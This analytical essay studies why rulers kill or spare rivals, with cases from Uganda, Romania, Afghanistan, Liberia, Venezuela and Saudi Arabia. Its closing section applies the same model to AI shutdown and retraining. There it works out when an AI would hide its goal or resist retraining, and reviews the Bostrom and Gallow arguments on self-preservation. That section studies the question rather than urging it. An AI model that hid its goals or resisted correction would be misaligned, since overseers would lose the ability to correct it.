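In 2010 Debs and Goemans included the leader's fate in a model of bargaining between states. Suppose that a concession to another country would raise a leader's chance of losing power by ten percentage points, and that a war would leave that chance unchanged but cause him a loss of 2 in other ways. With B = 10 and F = 0, his expected loss from the concession is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so he concedes. With F = 20, it is 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 3, so he fights. Fear of punishment can therefore cause a war that two safer leaders would have avoided.

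Debs and Goemans tested their argument by comparing kinds of regime. Albertus and Menaldo report that Debs and Goemans found autocrats more likely than democrats to be punished after leaving office. Under the model, autocrats should therefore find it harder to make concessions. But autocracies and democracies also differ in their press, their alliances and their control over the army, so even if autocrats fight more often, fear of punishment is only one of several possible reasons.

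### Idi Amin's purge and the invasion of Tanzania

In 1978, Uganda's economy was failing and the army, Idi Amin's main support, was restless. According to Goemans, Amin began to purge his inner circle. The most prominent victim was General Idris Mustafa Adrisi, his vice-president and the commander of the armed forces, who was in a highly suspicious car accident. Adrisi's supporters in the army, particularly in the Simba and Chui regiments, revolted. Amin's forces crushed the revolt, and the survivors fled to Tanzania. War with Tanzania began when Amin sent soldiers after them.

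Goemans reports that contemporaries agreed that Amin's main aim was to deal with the threat from his own army. One of them, Milton Obote, the president Amin had overthrown, called the invasion "a desperate measure", though he was living in exile in Tanzania and was hardly a neutral witness. Amin said he had acted as a precaution, to stop exiles from infiltrating Uganda. He may also have hoped that plunder would keep restless soldiers quiet for a while.

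When Tanzanian forces recaptured the border area that Amin had seized, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in a place where no Tanzanian troops had been. Tanzanian commanders concluded that the dead were mutineers whom Amin's men had executed and dumped there to make them look like battle casualties.

A ruler can use a war to kill his rivals as well as to distract them. Goemans compares Amin to King David, who sent Uriah the Hittite to die at the front. But Amin's purge came before the war and created the rebels he then pursued. Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles drove him out the following year. This evidence does not show what he expected to suffer if he lost power. When his enemies reached the capital, he fled abroad instead of making a last stand.

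Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, argues that coup attempts by insiders during a civil war depend most on whether people consider the ruler responsible for the war. A ruler who chooses war to deal with one group of officers may therefore affect whether others try to remove him.

### What makes a fall safer

Albertus and Menaldo find that an inherited constitution protects former dictators. Their main evidence is whether the last dictator before each of 113 transitions to democracy was punished with exile, prison or death within a year. In the 54 cases where the new democracy inherited a constitution written under a dictatorship, five dictators (9%) were punished, none of them by death. In the other 59 cases, 14 dictators (24%) were punished.

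Pinochet's constitution in Chile protected the old elite by making figures from his regime senators for life, tilting the electoral system in their favour and letting the armed forces choose their own head. In South Africa, the 1993 constitution gave the outgoing National Party a place in government until 1999 and protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement. These arrangements ease the commitment problem because the old elite keeps enough power to defend the bargain. Albertus and Menaldo add that opponents would need a broad coalition to overturn such a constitution, and that an attempt would alert the army and its allies to act together.

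A strong dictator might be able to impose a constitution and also escape punishment, even if the constitution did nothing to protect him. Albertus and Menaldo therefore used the age of the state and the strength of the dictatorship's legislature to predict which democracies would inherit a constitution. They found that the predicted differences in constitutions were related to the dictators' fates. This method works only if old states and strong legislatures do not protect former dictators in some other way.

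Albertus and Menaldo defend that assumption with examples. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and Hastings Banda of Malawi were powerful but left no protective constitution and were punished. B. J. Habibie of Indonesia was weak but left one and went unharmed. A statistical test also found no conflict between the two predictors, but it could miss a bias that they share. For example, a country with an old state and a working legislature may have courts that treat former rulers fairly under any constitution.

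Elections may also protect rulers. Tanaka (2016), in *Retirement Planning for Dictators*, found that 63.5% of autocrats who held a competitive election left power safely, compared with 39.7% of those who did not. An election counted as competitive if the law allowed opposition and more than one party, and voters had a choice of candidates, even if the election was unfair.

Tanaka offers two explanations. First, an election can give an autocrat some legitimacy, and foreign governments may be reluctant to punish him because doing so could discourage other autocrats from holding elections. Second, an autocrat can demand guarantees in return for an election. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana held competitive elections only after he had a constitution written that gave members of his regime immunity from prosecution at home.

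Autocrats who already feel safe may be more willing to risk an election, so safety could lead to elections rather than the reverse. Tanaka tried to correct for such differences by giving more weight to autocrats without elections who most resembled those with them in income, regime type, human rights record and other measured traits. Competitive elections still raised the likelihood of a safe exit by about 34%. Tanaka acknowledges that this correction cannot remove unmeasured differences, such as a private promise from the army.

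The result also depends partly on definitions. Tanaka counts every regular exit as safe because regular exits almost never led to punishment in the data. But an autocrat who loses an election and steps down has left regularly by definition, so elections would be linked to "safe" exits even if they did not change how former rulers were treated. Tanaka also counts natural deaths and suicides in office as regular exits, and therefore as safe, although neither is a safe retirement.

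Neither study shows that safety changes what rulers do. Albertus and Menaldo's data include only dictators whose countries became democratic, and leave out any who could have had similar terms but refused to give up power. Tanaka found that autocrats who held competitive elections lost power sooner than those who didn't. If they knew this beforehand, they accepted a shorter time in office in exchange for a safer exit, which would be strong evidence that fear mattered to them. But the study doesn't measure what they expected when they called the elections.

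Constitutional protections from punishment might persuade a ruler to hand over power sooner, but they would do little to protect his rivals while he stayed in office. A constitution can restrain an elected successor, but a general who seizes power can discard it. The protections therefore make a negotiated exit safer for the ruler while leaving a coup about as dangerous, so he would have as much reason as before to kill a general who threatened him.

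### Whether rulers with safe prospects leave more readily

Baturo, in *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders*, studies whether leaders are more willing to leave office when they have good prospects afterwards. Baturo recorded what 1,171 former leaders did after leaving office between 1960 and 2010. Of those not in exile or jail, almost half stayed in politics in some capacity, and nearly one in three retired completely. Others went into business, public service, charities, universities or international organisations.

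Baturo argues that leaders judge their own prospects by what happened to their predecessors. In developing countries, among leaders who left office by regular means, an average of 49% of their predecessors had both a good fate and a career after office. Among leaders who were ousted, many of whom had been reluctant to go, the average was 25%.

This comes closer to testing fear than the studies of constitutions and elections do, because the predecessors' fates came before the leader's decision. But a country with strong courts and settled rules will tend to treat former leaders well and also make the current one leave on time, whatever he expects to happen to him afterwards. Baturo accepts that democracy both produces successful former leaders and benefits from them. Baturo looks for the origin of the pattern in the first leaders after independence, whose choices may have depended more on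 their character because institutions were still weak. This helps only if their character was unrelated to how settled the country already was.

In his memoirs, Boris Yeltsin wrote that Russia's only precedent for how a former leader would be treated was Mikhail Gorbachev, who had received a state residence for life and buildings in Moscow for his foundation. Yeltsin said his government had wanted to establish that a former head of state could live openly and in peace. He was more guarded about his own retirement, writing that "one would suppose" he had tried to anticipate what would happen to him. Baturo reads this as an admission, but Yeltsin does not say outright that he had done so. He was also writing after he had left office, when he had good reason to present his departure as being for Russia's benefit.

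Term limits are useful for studying such decisions because they set a date by which a leader must leave or else change or break the rules. That date doesn't depend on when a rival becomes dangerous. If leaders who were likely to be safe after leaving office obeyed term limits more often than equally powerful leaders who were not, that would be evidence that their expectations affected their conduct. Baturo counts leaders who respected term limits as regular exits, but the comparison of 49% with 25% groups them with leaders who accepted defeat in an election.

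A leader may also obey a term limit because someone else enforces it. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania gave up the presidency in 1985 but remained chairman of the ruling party and, according to Baturo, prevented his successor from seeking a third term. The successor may have had good prospects in retirement, but he was also under pressure from Nyerere to leave.

Expecting a career after office is also different from expecting no punishment. A leader who expects no punishment (F = 0) may still dread obscurity, and a seat on a company board reduces what he loses by stepping down. But successful plotters rarely offer such positions to the ruler they depose. A ruler who looks forward to running a foundation might therefore retire on time, yet still kill a general whose coup would send him to prison.

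### What happened when exile became less safe

Britain's arrest of Augusto Pinochet in 1998 is the best test of whether expected punishment changes rulers' conduct, because few rulers could have influenced it. It was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes. Afterward, rulers who had committed atrocities could no longer assume they would be safe abroad.

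In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Krcmaric (2018) compared leaders who had presided over atrocities, whom he calls culpable, with those who had not. The two groups used to go into exile at nearly the same rate, but culpable leaders are now about six times less likely to do so than the others.

This comparison helps address two other explanations. If brutal rulers had always been more stubborn, they should also have gone into exile less often before 1998. If travel or asylum had become harder for every fallen leader, exile should have declined in both groups. Culpable leaders alone could still have faced some other change at about the same time, such as losing a foreign patron who had overlooked their crimes. It is also hard to separate the effect of Pinochet's arrest from that of the International Criminal Court, which states agreed to create in 1998, but this matters little for a test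 of fear because both made punishment more likely.

Some rulers may have wanted to go into exile but found no country willing to take them, so a decline in exile does not prove that rulers chose to stay. Host countries' promises also became less reliable. Charles Taylor of Liberia gave up power in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria. Under pressure from the United States and others, Nigeria agreed to hand him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

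Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), provides better evidence of a change in conduct. It found that after 1998 civil conflicts lasted significantly longer under culpable leaders, but found no such relationship before 1998. Krcmaric's explanation is that leaders who can't escape abroad keep fighting in the hope of a recovery, as Goemans argued of the German and Russian leaders. But rebels who expected foreign courts to punish a ruler may also have become less willing to offer him terms, which would have prolonged the war even if he was as willing to stop as before.

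In 2006 the political scientist Michael Gilligan published a model in which the International Criminal Court makes exile rarer without keeping brutal rulers in power for longer. In the model, some leaders facing overthrow surrender to the court once other states refuse them asylum. The decline in exile is consistent with both Gilligan's argument and Krcmaric's, so the longer wars are better evidence for Krcmaric's.

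Krcmaric also found that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. He argues that leaders who have not committed atrocities avoid them to keep exile available. Similarly, in the killing game, a harsher punishment restrains rulers with clean records but gives rulers with bloody records more reason to kill. The evidence for restraint is weaker than the evidence on exile, because it comes from comparing two periods without a control group of leaders unaffected by the threat of prosecution. Atrocities might have become rarer for other reasons, such as changes in the kinds of war governments were fighting.

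These findings do not apply directly to the killing of rivals. International courts prosecute massacres and other mass crimes, and a ruler is unlikely to face them for having one general shot, so the threat of prosecution gives a ruler with a clean record little extra reason to spare a general. But a ruler who has already massacred civilians now has fewer safe places to go if a coup removes him. His F is therefore higher, and killing one more person barely raises it. If fear of punishment leads rulers to kill their rivals, culpable rulers should have become more likely to do so after 1998, compared with other rulers.

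Existing records allow only a rough test of this prediction. The data in *Purging Militaries* cover only about seven years after Pinochet's arrest, and a researcher would first need to sort them into killings and arrests. The researcher would also have to account for the longer civil wars. Officers in a long war have more chances to turn on their ruler, and he might kill more of them for that reason even if he did not fear prosecution.

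## Cases in which the motives for killing or sparing were recorded

Comparisons of many rulers can show that those with more to fear behave differently, but not why a particular ruler had a rival killed. For a few killings, people who took part in the decision later explained it, and the order of events is known well enough to check their explanations. If they killed a man because they feared his return, their plans should have changed when his return began to look likely.

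This evidence has weaknesses. People who order a killing nearly always call it necessary, often years later and sometimes to a prosecutor. Famous cases are also unusual, since historians write little about rivals who retire quietly. Egorov and Sonin used the Afghan, Liberian and Venezuelan histories to illustrate the killing game, so these cases can't independently test the model, but they can still show where it is wrong about the motive.

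### Romania: fear of a rescue

Nicolae Ceaușescu fled Bucharest by helicopter on 22 December 1989 as crowds stormed the Central Committee building. By evening he and his wife Elena were prisoners in the army garrison at Târgoviște. Ion Iliescu, a communist official whom Ceaușescu had pushed aside years before, took power as head of the new National Salvation Front. On Christmas Day a military court tried the couple for about an hour, and soldiers shot them in the courtyard.

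Later testimony described the decision to execute Ceaușescu as "either them, or us". The Front's leaders had given a similar reason within weeks. Richard Andrew Hall, in *Was Nicolae Ceausescu's Execution Really Necessary?*, reports that Iliescu, Petre Roman and Silviu Brucan all said military considerations had prevailed. They feared that the Securitate, Ceaușescu's secret police, would free him. Brucan said that "we would have been heading for a bloodbath" if that had happened. The three kept to the same account even after they became bitter enemies, which makes it somewhat more credible, although they also shared the blame for the killing.

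The order of events supports them. On the evening of 22 December, Iliescu promised on live television that Ceaușescu would face a public trial. Gelu Voican Voiculescu, another member of the Front, said in 1992 that he changed Iliescu's mind on the morning of the 24th, after a night of attacks, by asking "do you want to end up like Allende?" Salvador Allende, the president of Chile, had died in the 1973 coup. Hall points out in *3 Pieces of Evidence* that Voican Voiculescu had fallen out with Iliescu by 1992 and had no reason to do him a favour. At eight in the evening on the 24th, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Trial and Execution*, Iliescu wrote down the decision to set up a special military court.

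The political scientist Vladimir Tismăneanu argues instead that the Front shot Ceaușescu to get rid of a dangerous witness and to avoid a trial of communism itself. Hall disputes this. Ceaușescu knew as much about the Front's leaders on the 22nd as he did on the 24th, yet they began by promising a public trial, which suggests that silencing him was not their main aim. Some of them may still have had this motive. General Victor Stănculescu, who organised the trial, had taken part in the repression of protesters in Timișoara, and a court later convicted him for it. He had far more to fear from Ceaușescu's testimony than did Voican Voiculescu, a geologist whom Ceaușescu's police had jailed.

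Whether anyone was trying to rescue Ceaușescu is still disputed. Ursu and Bădilă (2025), in *The Fall of the Last East European Dictator and Its Aftermath*, argue that Securitate loyalists were following a long-prepared plan to return him to power by spreading terror. By their figures, about 300 people a day died between 22 and 25 December. After television showed the trial, the number fell to 68 on the 26th and 10 on the 29th. Voican Voiculescu, in PressOne's *Gelu Voican Voiculescu* (2018), also said that the new leaders were "hunted" until the execution brought quiet, but he was under criminal investigation over the revolution when he said this.

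In The Irish Times' *Christmas execution left revolution questions unanswered for Romania*, the former military prosecutor Dan Voinea says there were no such loyalists. He says that he cannot name a single "terrorist" who was killed, injured or caught, and that Iliescu and others spread the story to keep people at home. Prosecutors charged Iliescu and Voican Voiculescu with crimes against humanity in 2019. In October 2026, the European Court of Human Rights again faulted Romania for delays in the inquiry, in a ruling that cost the state €530,000, the news site Realitatea reported in *România, condamnată din nou la CEDO pentru Dosarul Revoluției* (2026).

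The fall in deaths can't settle the dispute. Ceaușescu's death would have left any loyalists fighting to restore him with no reason to continue, but news of it could also have calmed nervous soldiers who were shooting at one another in the dark.

People's behaviour at the time is better evidence of what they believed. The commanders at Târgoviște dressed the Ceaușescus in army greatcoats, moved them from room to room and hid them for six hours in an armoured vehicle. They thought the Securitate was listening to their calls, so they lied to Bucharest about where the prisoners were. When the officials sent to hold the trial landed, they asked to go to the "nearby wood" where they thought the army was hiding the couple. One officer said it would have taken a division to capture the barracks. The Front's leaders, who thought the couple were hidden in a wood, may have overestimated how easy a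 rescue would be, and so how much safer they would be if they killed Ceaușescu instead of holding him.

Romania's new leaders had good reason to expect no mercy from Nicolae Ceaușescu if he returned to power. At his trial he refused to recognise the court and called its members "putschists", according to the transcript published by World History Commons. Foreign pressure explains little about the execution, since the White House criticised it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Romania*.

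Ceaușescu had once spared a possible successor, Iliescu, who lost his place in the leadership in 1971. Iliescu spent the next eighteen years in increasingly minor jobs, the last as director of a technical publishing house, under daily surveillance. Voican Voiculescu recalled that the whole country expected Iliescu to take over when Ceaușescu died. Stiripesurse.ro's *See, Nicu, I told you to finish him* reports a former militia officer's claim that when Elena Ceaușescu heard in captivity who had taken power, she told her husband, "See, Nicu, I told you to finish him back then". If the claim is true, she had recommended a preventive killing and he had refused. But killing Iliescu would probably not have saved them, because crowds and a wavering army brought Ceaușescu down, and someone else would have led the new government.

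The killing game accounts for the execution fairly well, but no series of killings followed. Iliescu lost the presidency in an election in 1996, won it back in 2000 and left office again in 2004. His opponents had no need to kill him, because he could return only by winning an election.

### Afghanistan: two colleagues who each expected the other to strike

Mohammed Daoud took power in Afghanistan in 1973 by deposing his cousin, King Zahir Shah, who lived on in exile in Italy. In April 1978 Daoud ordered the arrest of the leaders of the communist party, which had followers among military officers. The police were slow to take one of the leaders, Hafizullah Amin, to prison, and he used the delay to send orders for a coup. Officers attacked the palace the next day and killed Daoud and many of his relatives.

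Daoud's purge gave the communists a strong reason to strike at once. In Sudduth's model, the elite likewise attacks when it sees a purge coming and is strong enough to win. Daoud's killing is harder to attribute to fear. He had spared the king, so the talion law did not require his successors to kill him. By most accounts he refused to surrender, and he may have died only because the fighting reached him.

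Nur Muhammad Taraki became head of Afghanistan's new government, with Amin as his deputy. By September 1979 each was trying to remove the other. On 13 September Moscow ruled out using its own troops to arrest Amin and told its ambassador to try to reconcile the two men, according to translated Soviet records in the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Decisions on Afghanistan (excerpts)* (1979). The next day Amin went to see Taraki, whose guards opened fire on him, but he escaped. *CPSU CC Politburo Decision with report by Gromyko, Ustinov, and Tsvigun* (1979), which includes a report dated 15 September, describes the ultimatums Amin had given Taraki and discusses how to restrain Amin's repression of Taraki's supporters. Amin took over the leadership, locked Taraki up and had him killed within weeks.

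Accounts differ on whether Taraki ordered the shooting, but either way Amin now had good reason to think that Taraki wanted him dead. Taraki could see that Amin was removing his allies and would soon be able to remove him too. Neither could make a promise that the other would believe. Nikita Khrushchev later described a similar fear of Lavrenty Beria, the Soviet security chief whom he and his colleagues arrested in 1953. Taraki and Amin left no such frank accounts, so their fears have to be inferred from what they did.

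Amin did not need to kill Taraki to win the struggle, because Taraki was already his prisoner. The killing made Amin safer only if somebody might have put Taraki back in power, and the Soviet Union was the most likely to do so. If that was Amin's reasoning, it was a bad mistake, because Soviet leaders could replace Amin with another Afghan communist, Babrak Karmal. Taraki's death took away few of their options and gave them a grievance. *Politbiuro Report on Afghanistan* (Andropov and Gromyko, 1979) begins its explanation of the invasion with Taraki's murder.

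That report is also a justification, written four days after Soviet forces killed Amin. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that Moscow's real fear was that Amin was about to side with the Americans. A KGB insider quoted in Time's *The Soviets* said the agency suspected Amin of working with the CIA but had no proof. The Soviet leaders therefore had him killed for foreign policy reasons, which the killing game leaves out.

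Amin had killed a helpless rival at home out of fear, but he trusted his Soviet allies and had repeatedly asked Moscow for troops. He seems not to have expected the Soviets to attack him. On 27 December someone poisoned him, and two Soviet doctors who knew nothing of the plot spent hours reviving him. That evening KGB special forces stormed the palace and killed him and members of his family, according to RFE/RL (2019), which interviewed his interior minister.

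The Soviet presence then interrupted the killing of deposed leaders. When Mohammad Najibullah replaced Karmal in 1986, Karmal survived and later lived in Moscow. The Soviet Union had arranged the change and could protect him, whereas neither Taraki nor Amin could have relied on such protection. Najibullah lost power in 1992, after the Soviet army had left, and the Taliban killed him when they took Kabul in 1996.

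### Liberia: revenge first, fear later

On 12 April 1980 Samuel Doe, a master sergeant, led a small group of enlisted men into the presidential mansion in Monrovia, where they killed President William Tolbert. Cocorioko's *After the Takeover, Revenge* reports that 26 of Tolbert's supporters also died in the fighting. Five days later the new government put 14 former officials on trial without due process. On 22 April soldiers tied 13 of them to stakes and shot them in public, according to a chronology from Smart News Liberia (2026).

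The men who killed President Tolbert had obvious reasons to do so. They were few and almost unknown, and if he had lived, he might have rallied loyal troops within hours. They could also guess what he would do to them if the coup failed. Three days earlier, his government had declared members of the opposition "wanted dead or alive".

Fear is a much weaker explanation for the deaths of the 13 officials. They were prisoners with no troops, and Doe had already held power for ten days. Prison or exile would have removed most of any threat they posed. A ruler worried only about their return would also have had little reason to kill them on a beach in front of a crowd.

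Revenge fits better. Tolbert and most of his ministers were Americo-Liberians, descendants of settlers from the United States. This minority had governed the country since the nineteenth century. In 1979 the government's forces killed people protesting a rise in the price of rice; McMaster University (2021) puts the dead in the hundreds. Witnesses in The Advocates for Human Rights' *Human Rights Abuses During the Rice Riots and Doe Era* described soldiers who were reluctant to fire on the crowd, and one noted that the troops were mostly indigenous Liberians under an Americo-Liberian president. Shooting Tolbert's ministers may also have won Doe support among people who hated the old order, which would make ambition a motive as well.

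Doe's later killings fit the fear explanation more closely. In 1981 he had his deputy, Thomas Weh Syen, executed for an alleged plot. Two years later he tried to demote Thomas Quiwonkpa, the popular commander of the army, who had taken part with him in the 1980 coup. Quiwonkpa fled abroad and returned in 1985 to attempt a coup, and Doe's soldiers killed him. By then Doe could hardly expect a peaceful retirement. One more killing added little to the punishment he would face if he lost power, and he had seen that an exiled rival could return and try to overthrow him.

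Doe's first killings also made him enemies he could have avoided. In 1980, soldiers seized Tolbert's son, A. B. Tolbert, from the French embassy and killed him. The younger Tolbert had married into the household of Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the president of neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, who later supported the rebels who invaded Liberia in 1989. The killing therefore made Doe more likely to lose power and put him in more danger if he did.

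In September 1990 rebels under Prince Johnson captured Doe in Monrovia, tortured him on camera and killed him. The talion law predicts Doe's death, since he had killed the president before him. But Johnson also had reasons to want revenge. He had served under Quiwonkpa, and Doe's soldiers had massacred civilians from his home region after the failed coup of 1985. Johnson had himself filmed drinking beer while his men cut off Doe's ear, which he didn't need to do if he only wanted to prevent a comeback. The model predicts the outcome correctly, but revenge would have led to it too, without any calculation about Doe's reputation or his chances of returning.

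### Venezuela: rivals who returned the favour

Egorov and Sonin count 56 changes of leader in Venezuela between 1830 and 1964. Fourteen of them were comebacks by people who had held power before, and no ruler had a fallen predecessor executed. Luck probably doesn't explain the absence of executions. If only 20 of the 56 changes had been irregular, and each had carried the usual one-in-five risk of death, the chance of no deaths would have been about 1%. The one-in-five figure comes from a later period, which makes this estimate too high, but it also includes assassinations as well as executions, which makes the estimate too low.

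Two Venezuelan generals, José Antonio Páez and José Tadeo Monagas, each spared the other after defeating him. Páez, the country's first president, put down a revolt by Monagas in 1835 and pardoned him. Monagas became president in 1847 with Páez's support, but the two soon fell out. Páez rebelled and lost, and Monagas jailed him and sent him into exile. Another revolt overthrew Monagas in 1858. Páez returned to rule as dictator from 1861 to 1863, and Monagas led a successful rebellion in 1868.

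Sparing hurt both men, since each let a rival live who went on to fight again, but it also allowed each of them to survive and make a comeback. The killing game predicts this pattern when both players have clean records and expect mercy from each other. The pattern is clear from what the two men did, but without evidence from their own writing it is impossible to say whether they spared each other with their own next defeat in mind. They had been comrades in the war of independence, and may have shown mercy out of loyalty or a sense of honour.

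Venezuela abolished the death penalty for political crimes in 1849 and for all crimes in 1863, which may have helped protect defeated rivals. A ruler who wanted a rival dead could get around the law, so it probably worked mainly by shaping what each side expected from the other. The law may equally have formalized an existing habit of sparing rivals.

Rulers may also have gained little by killing a rival. Magyar (2026), in *Informality and Patronalism in Venezuela*, argues that patron-client ties have persisted in Venezuela under very different regimes. Followers who depend on a general as their patron look for another when he dies, and nineteenth-century Venezuela had many generals who could take his place.

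The mercy shown to former presidents did not always extend to other rivals. In 1872 President Antonio Guzmán Blanco had General Matías Salazar, a former ally who had rebelled against him, tried by a council of officers and shot. In 1907 President Cipriano Castro ordered the shooting of General Antonio Paredes, who had landed with a small force to start a revolt. Both men had already taken up arms, so these killings were not preventive. Because neither had ever ruled Venezuela, a count of what happened to fallen presidents leaves them out, and is therefore weak evidence of how safe it was to be a president's rival. It also leaves out the many opponents who died in the prisons of Juan Vicente Gómez, who took power in 1908 while Castro was abroad for medical treatment and kept it until he died in 1935.

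### Saudi Arabia: a rival held but not killed

As far as anyone outside the court knows, the Saudi case is the only one of the five in which the victim had done nothing against the ruler. In 2017 King Salman dismissed Muhammad bin Nayef as crown prince and gave the title to his own son, Mohammed bin Salman. Bin Nayef pledged allegiance to his replacement on camera, but the authorities still arrested him in 2020. Goldring and Matthews describe him as the biggest threat to bin Salman's succession. He had run the interior ministry, had his own following in the security services and was well liked in Washington.

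If the treason charge had no real plot behind it, his arrest was preventive. Goldring and Matthews argue that he was imprisoned rather than killed because detention cleared bin Salman's path to the throne without provoking other members of the family, whereas an execution would have shocked the House of Saud and put the succession at risk. Imprisonment is also the more common choice in their wider data. They infer the motive in this case from the circumstances, and neither bin Salman nor the king has explained the decision.

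Foreign pressure is a better explanation than scruples for why bin Salman spared bin Nayef. Bin Nayef had worked closely with the CIA against al-Qaeda, and his death would have angered officials whose support bin Salman needed, especially after the outcry over the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Scruples are unlikely because US intelligence concluded that bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents killed in the consulate in Istanbul in 2018. Khashoggi had no claim to the throne and no powerful relatives to avenge him.

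It is unclear how bin Salman would be treated if he lost power. The royal family deposed King Saud in 1964 and let him go into exile, where he died five years later. That precedent suggests a fairly mild fate, which would give bin Salman little reason to kill out of fear. But he has detained senior princes and taken money from others, and they might treat him more harshly than their fathers treated Saud. Sparing bin Nayef preserves some chance that bin Salman would be spared too, as sparing a rival does in the killing game for a ruler who has never killed one.

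Mohammed bin Salman has kept his position so far. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026) reported that the king reappointed the whole cabinet in August 2026, with bin Salman as prime minister.

The outcome fits badly with one of Egorov and Sonin's predictions. They expect more killing where few people can claim the throne, and a ruling family seems to be the clearest example. Saudi law does leave hundreds of possible claimants, because any son or grandson of the kingdom's founder can become king, but few of them had the experience and armed following that made bin Nayef dangerous. His relatives could not easily have replaced him as a challenger, but they could have punished his killer, and the killing game leaves out relatives who are not themselves contending for the throne.

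## What shutdown or modification would cost an AI

The Saudi authorities could lock up Muhammad bin Nayef, but they could not change what he wanted. AI developers can stop a system from running or retrain it to pursue something else. Whether the system stands to lose as much as a fallen ruler depends on which of these they do and on what it wants. Here, an AI "wants" something if it tends to choose actions that bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything.

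### Pause, shutdown, replacement and modification

When developers pause an AI, they later restart it with the same goals. If they shut it down permanently, they may also delete its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it behaves. If they replace it, a newer system does its work and the old weights stay in storage. If they modify it, it keeps running with different goals.

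*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI offline for a time without doing it permanent harm. Rulers have no real equivalent to such a pause, since someone else would take power in the meantime.

B and F apply to AI with some adjustment. B is the value to the AI of being able to act, using its computers, tools and contact with people. F is whatever its fate adds to the loss of that ability. A ruler can survive losing office, but permanent shutdown ends an AI's existence along with its power to act, so the size of F depends on whether the AI cares about existing.

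### Three kinds of AI

A self-preserving AI values its continued existence as an end in itself. It might give up every tool and task for a guarantee that it would keep running, so most of its loss is F. An outcome-driven AI wants the world to be a certain way and values its own existence only as a means to that end. A short-task AI wants one limited thing done, such as delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible, an example from Gallow's paper on what AIs with unknown goals would do.

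| What developers do | Self-preserving AI | Outcome-driven AI | Short-task AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause it | Loses little if it expects a restart | Loses little unless the timing matters | Loses time during the task, and nothing afterwards |
| Shut it down for good | Loses nearly everything | Loses the difference its work would have made | Loses the unfinished task |
| Replace it and keep the weights | Depends on whether storage counts as continuing | Depends on the successor's goals | Loses nothing if the successor finishes promptly |
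| Modify its goals | Depends on what it regards as itself | May lose more than by shutdown | Loses the unfinished task |

Whether shutdown or modification would end a self-preserving AI depends on what it regards as itself. If it identifies with its weights, it survives in storage even if nobody ever runs it again, but retraining gradually destroys it. An AI that identifies with a running process might end when paused but survive retraining that never interrupted the process. A ruler does not face this question, because his body, memories and aims all stop together when he dies.

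An AI with a short task loses the least from shutdown or modification, and only while the task lasts. But the task may be less limited than it looks. For example, an AI that wants to be certain the milk has arrived could keep checking the fridge, and one that wants the fridge to always have milk is outcome-driven.

### A worked example

Suppose an outcome-driven AI has the goal of maximizing the amount of forest in the world. Judged by that present goal, the outcome is worth 100 if the AI keeps acting. It is worth 40 if the developers shut the AI down for good, because people plant trees too, and 10 if they retrain it to clear forests. The AI would rank these outcomes differently after retraining, but it makes its choice before then.

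This AI loses 60 (B) if it is shut down. If it is retrained, it loses that 60 and a further 30 (F), for a total of 90. Suppose that a precaution, such as hiding its goal, would cut the chance of either event by 0.05 but leave the AI 4 worse off. The AI does not take the precaution against shutdown, because it would gain only 0.05 × 60 = 3, but it does take it against retraining, because it would gain 0.05 × 90 = 4.5.

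An AI avoids most of this loss if its successor has the same goal. If the successor would achieve an outcome worth 95 instead of 100, the AI loses only 5 by stepping aside, and the same precaution is worth 0.25.

Modification can be as good for an AI as shutdown, or better. Mild retraining might leave the AI planting slightly fewer trees, for an outcome worth 85, and it would then much prefer retraining to shutdown. The two are equally bad if the developers would build a forest-clearing system in any case, because shutting down the old AI and training a new one for that job leads to an outcome worth 10, the same as retraining the old one.

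The threat of retraining can restrain an AI that otherwise expects only shutdown. If its developers will retrain it after a failed attempt to resist, resisting beats accepting shutdown only when the chance of success is above one in three, since 10 + 90/3 = 40. An AI that already expects retraining has no such reason to hold back, like the ruler in the killing game whom any successor will execute.

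### Whether most goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

The forest AI's goal gives it a reason to stay on. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that nearly all goals do this. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he expected any efficient goal-directed system to try to become more efficient, keep its goals unchanged, gain resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody had programmed it to. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to avoid being turned off during the game.

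The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive. It will also do more for the goal later if it still holds that goal, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its goals. Bostrom considered keeping goals "even more fundamental than survival" for software, which can copy itself and move between machines. The forest AI's numbers are consistent with this, at least when the retraining is hostile.

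Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but most don't try to become billionaires because it would take effort and they would likely fail. The simple rule requires d(B + F) to exceed k, so a large B + F is not enough.

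Gallow then asked what an AI would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In any single choice between two actions, such an AI is as likely to prefer one as the other, so there is no general bias towards survival. But Gallow found a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards having more choices later.

A small example illustrates the bias towards keeping desires. An AI can keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or change its desires and get the first prize. Two of the three possible results leave its desires unchanged, so if its present desires rank the results at random, one of those two will come top two times in three. Gallow, one of Bostrom's main critics, accepts that such an AI may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change its desires. Gallow and Bostrom therefore agree more about modification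 than about shutdown.

The bias towards more choices might lead an AI to favour survival. Suppose that shutdown leads to one result and staying on lets the AI choose among four. A random ranking of the five results then favours staying on four times in five. Gallow warns against this inference with a game of Russian roulette. The AI can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, which kills it one time in six and otherwise gives it the same choice again. Random desires favour playing, because playing leads to more choices. The example shows that wanting choices differs from wanting to survive, but it depends on a safe option that leaves the AI alive with nothing further to decide. An AI that avoids shutdown usually keeps its choices.

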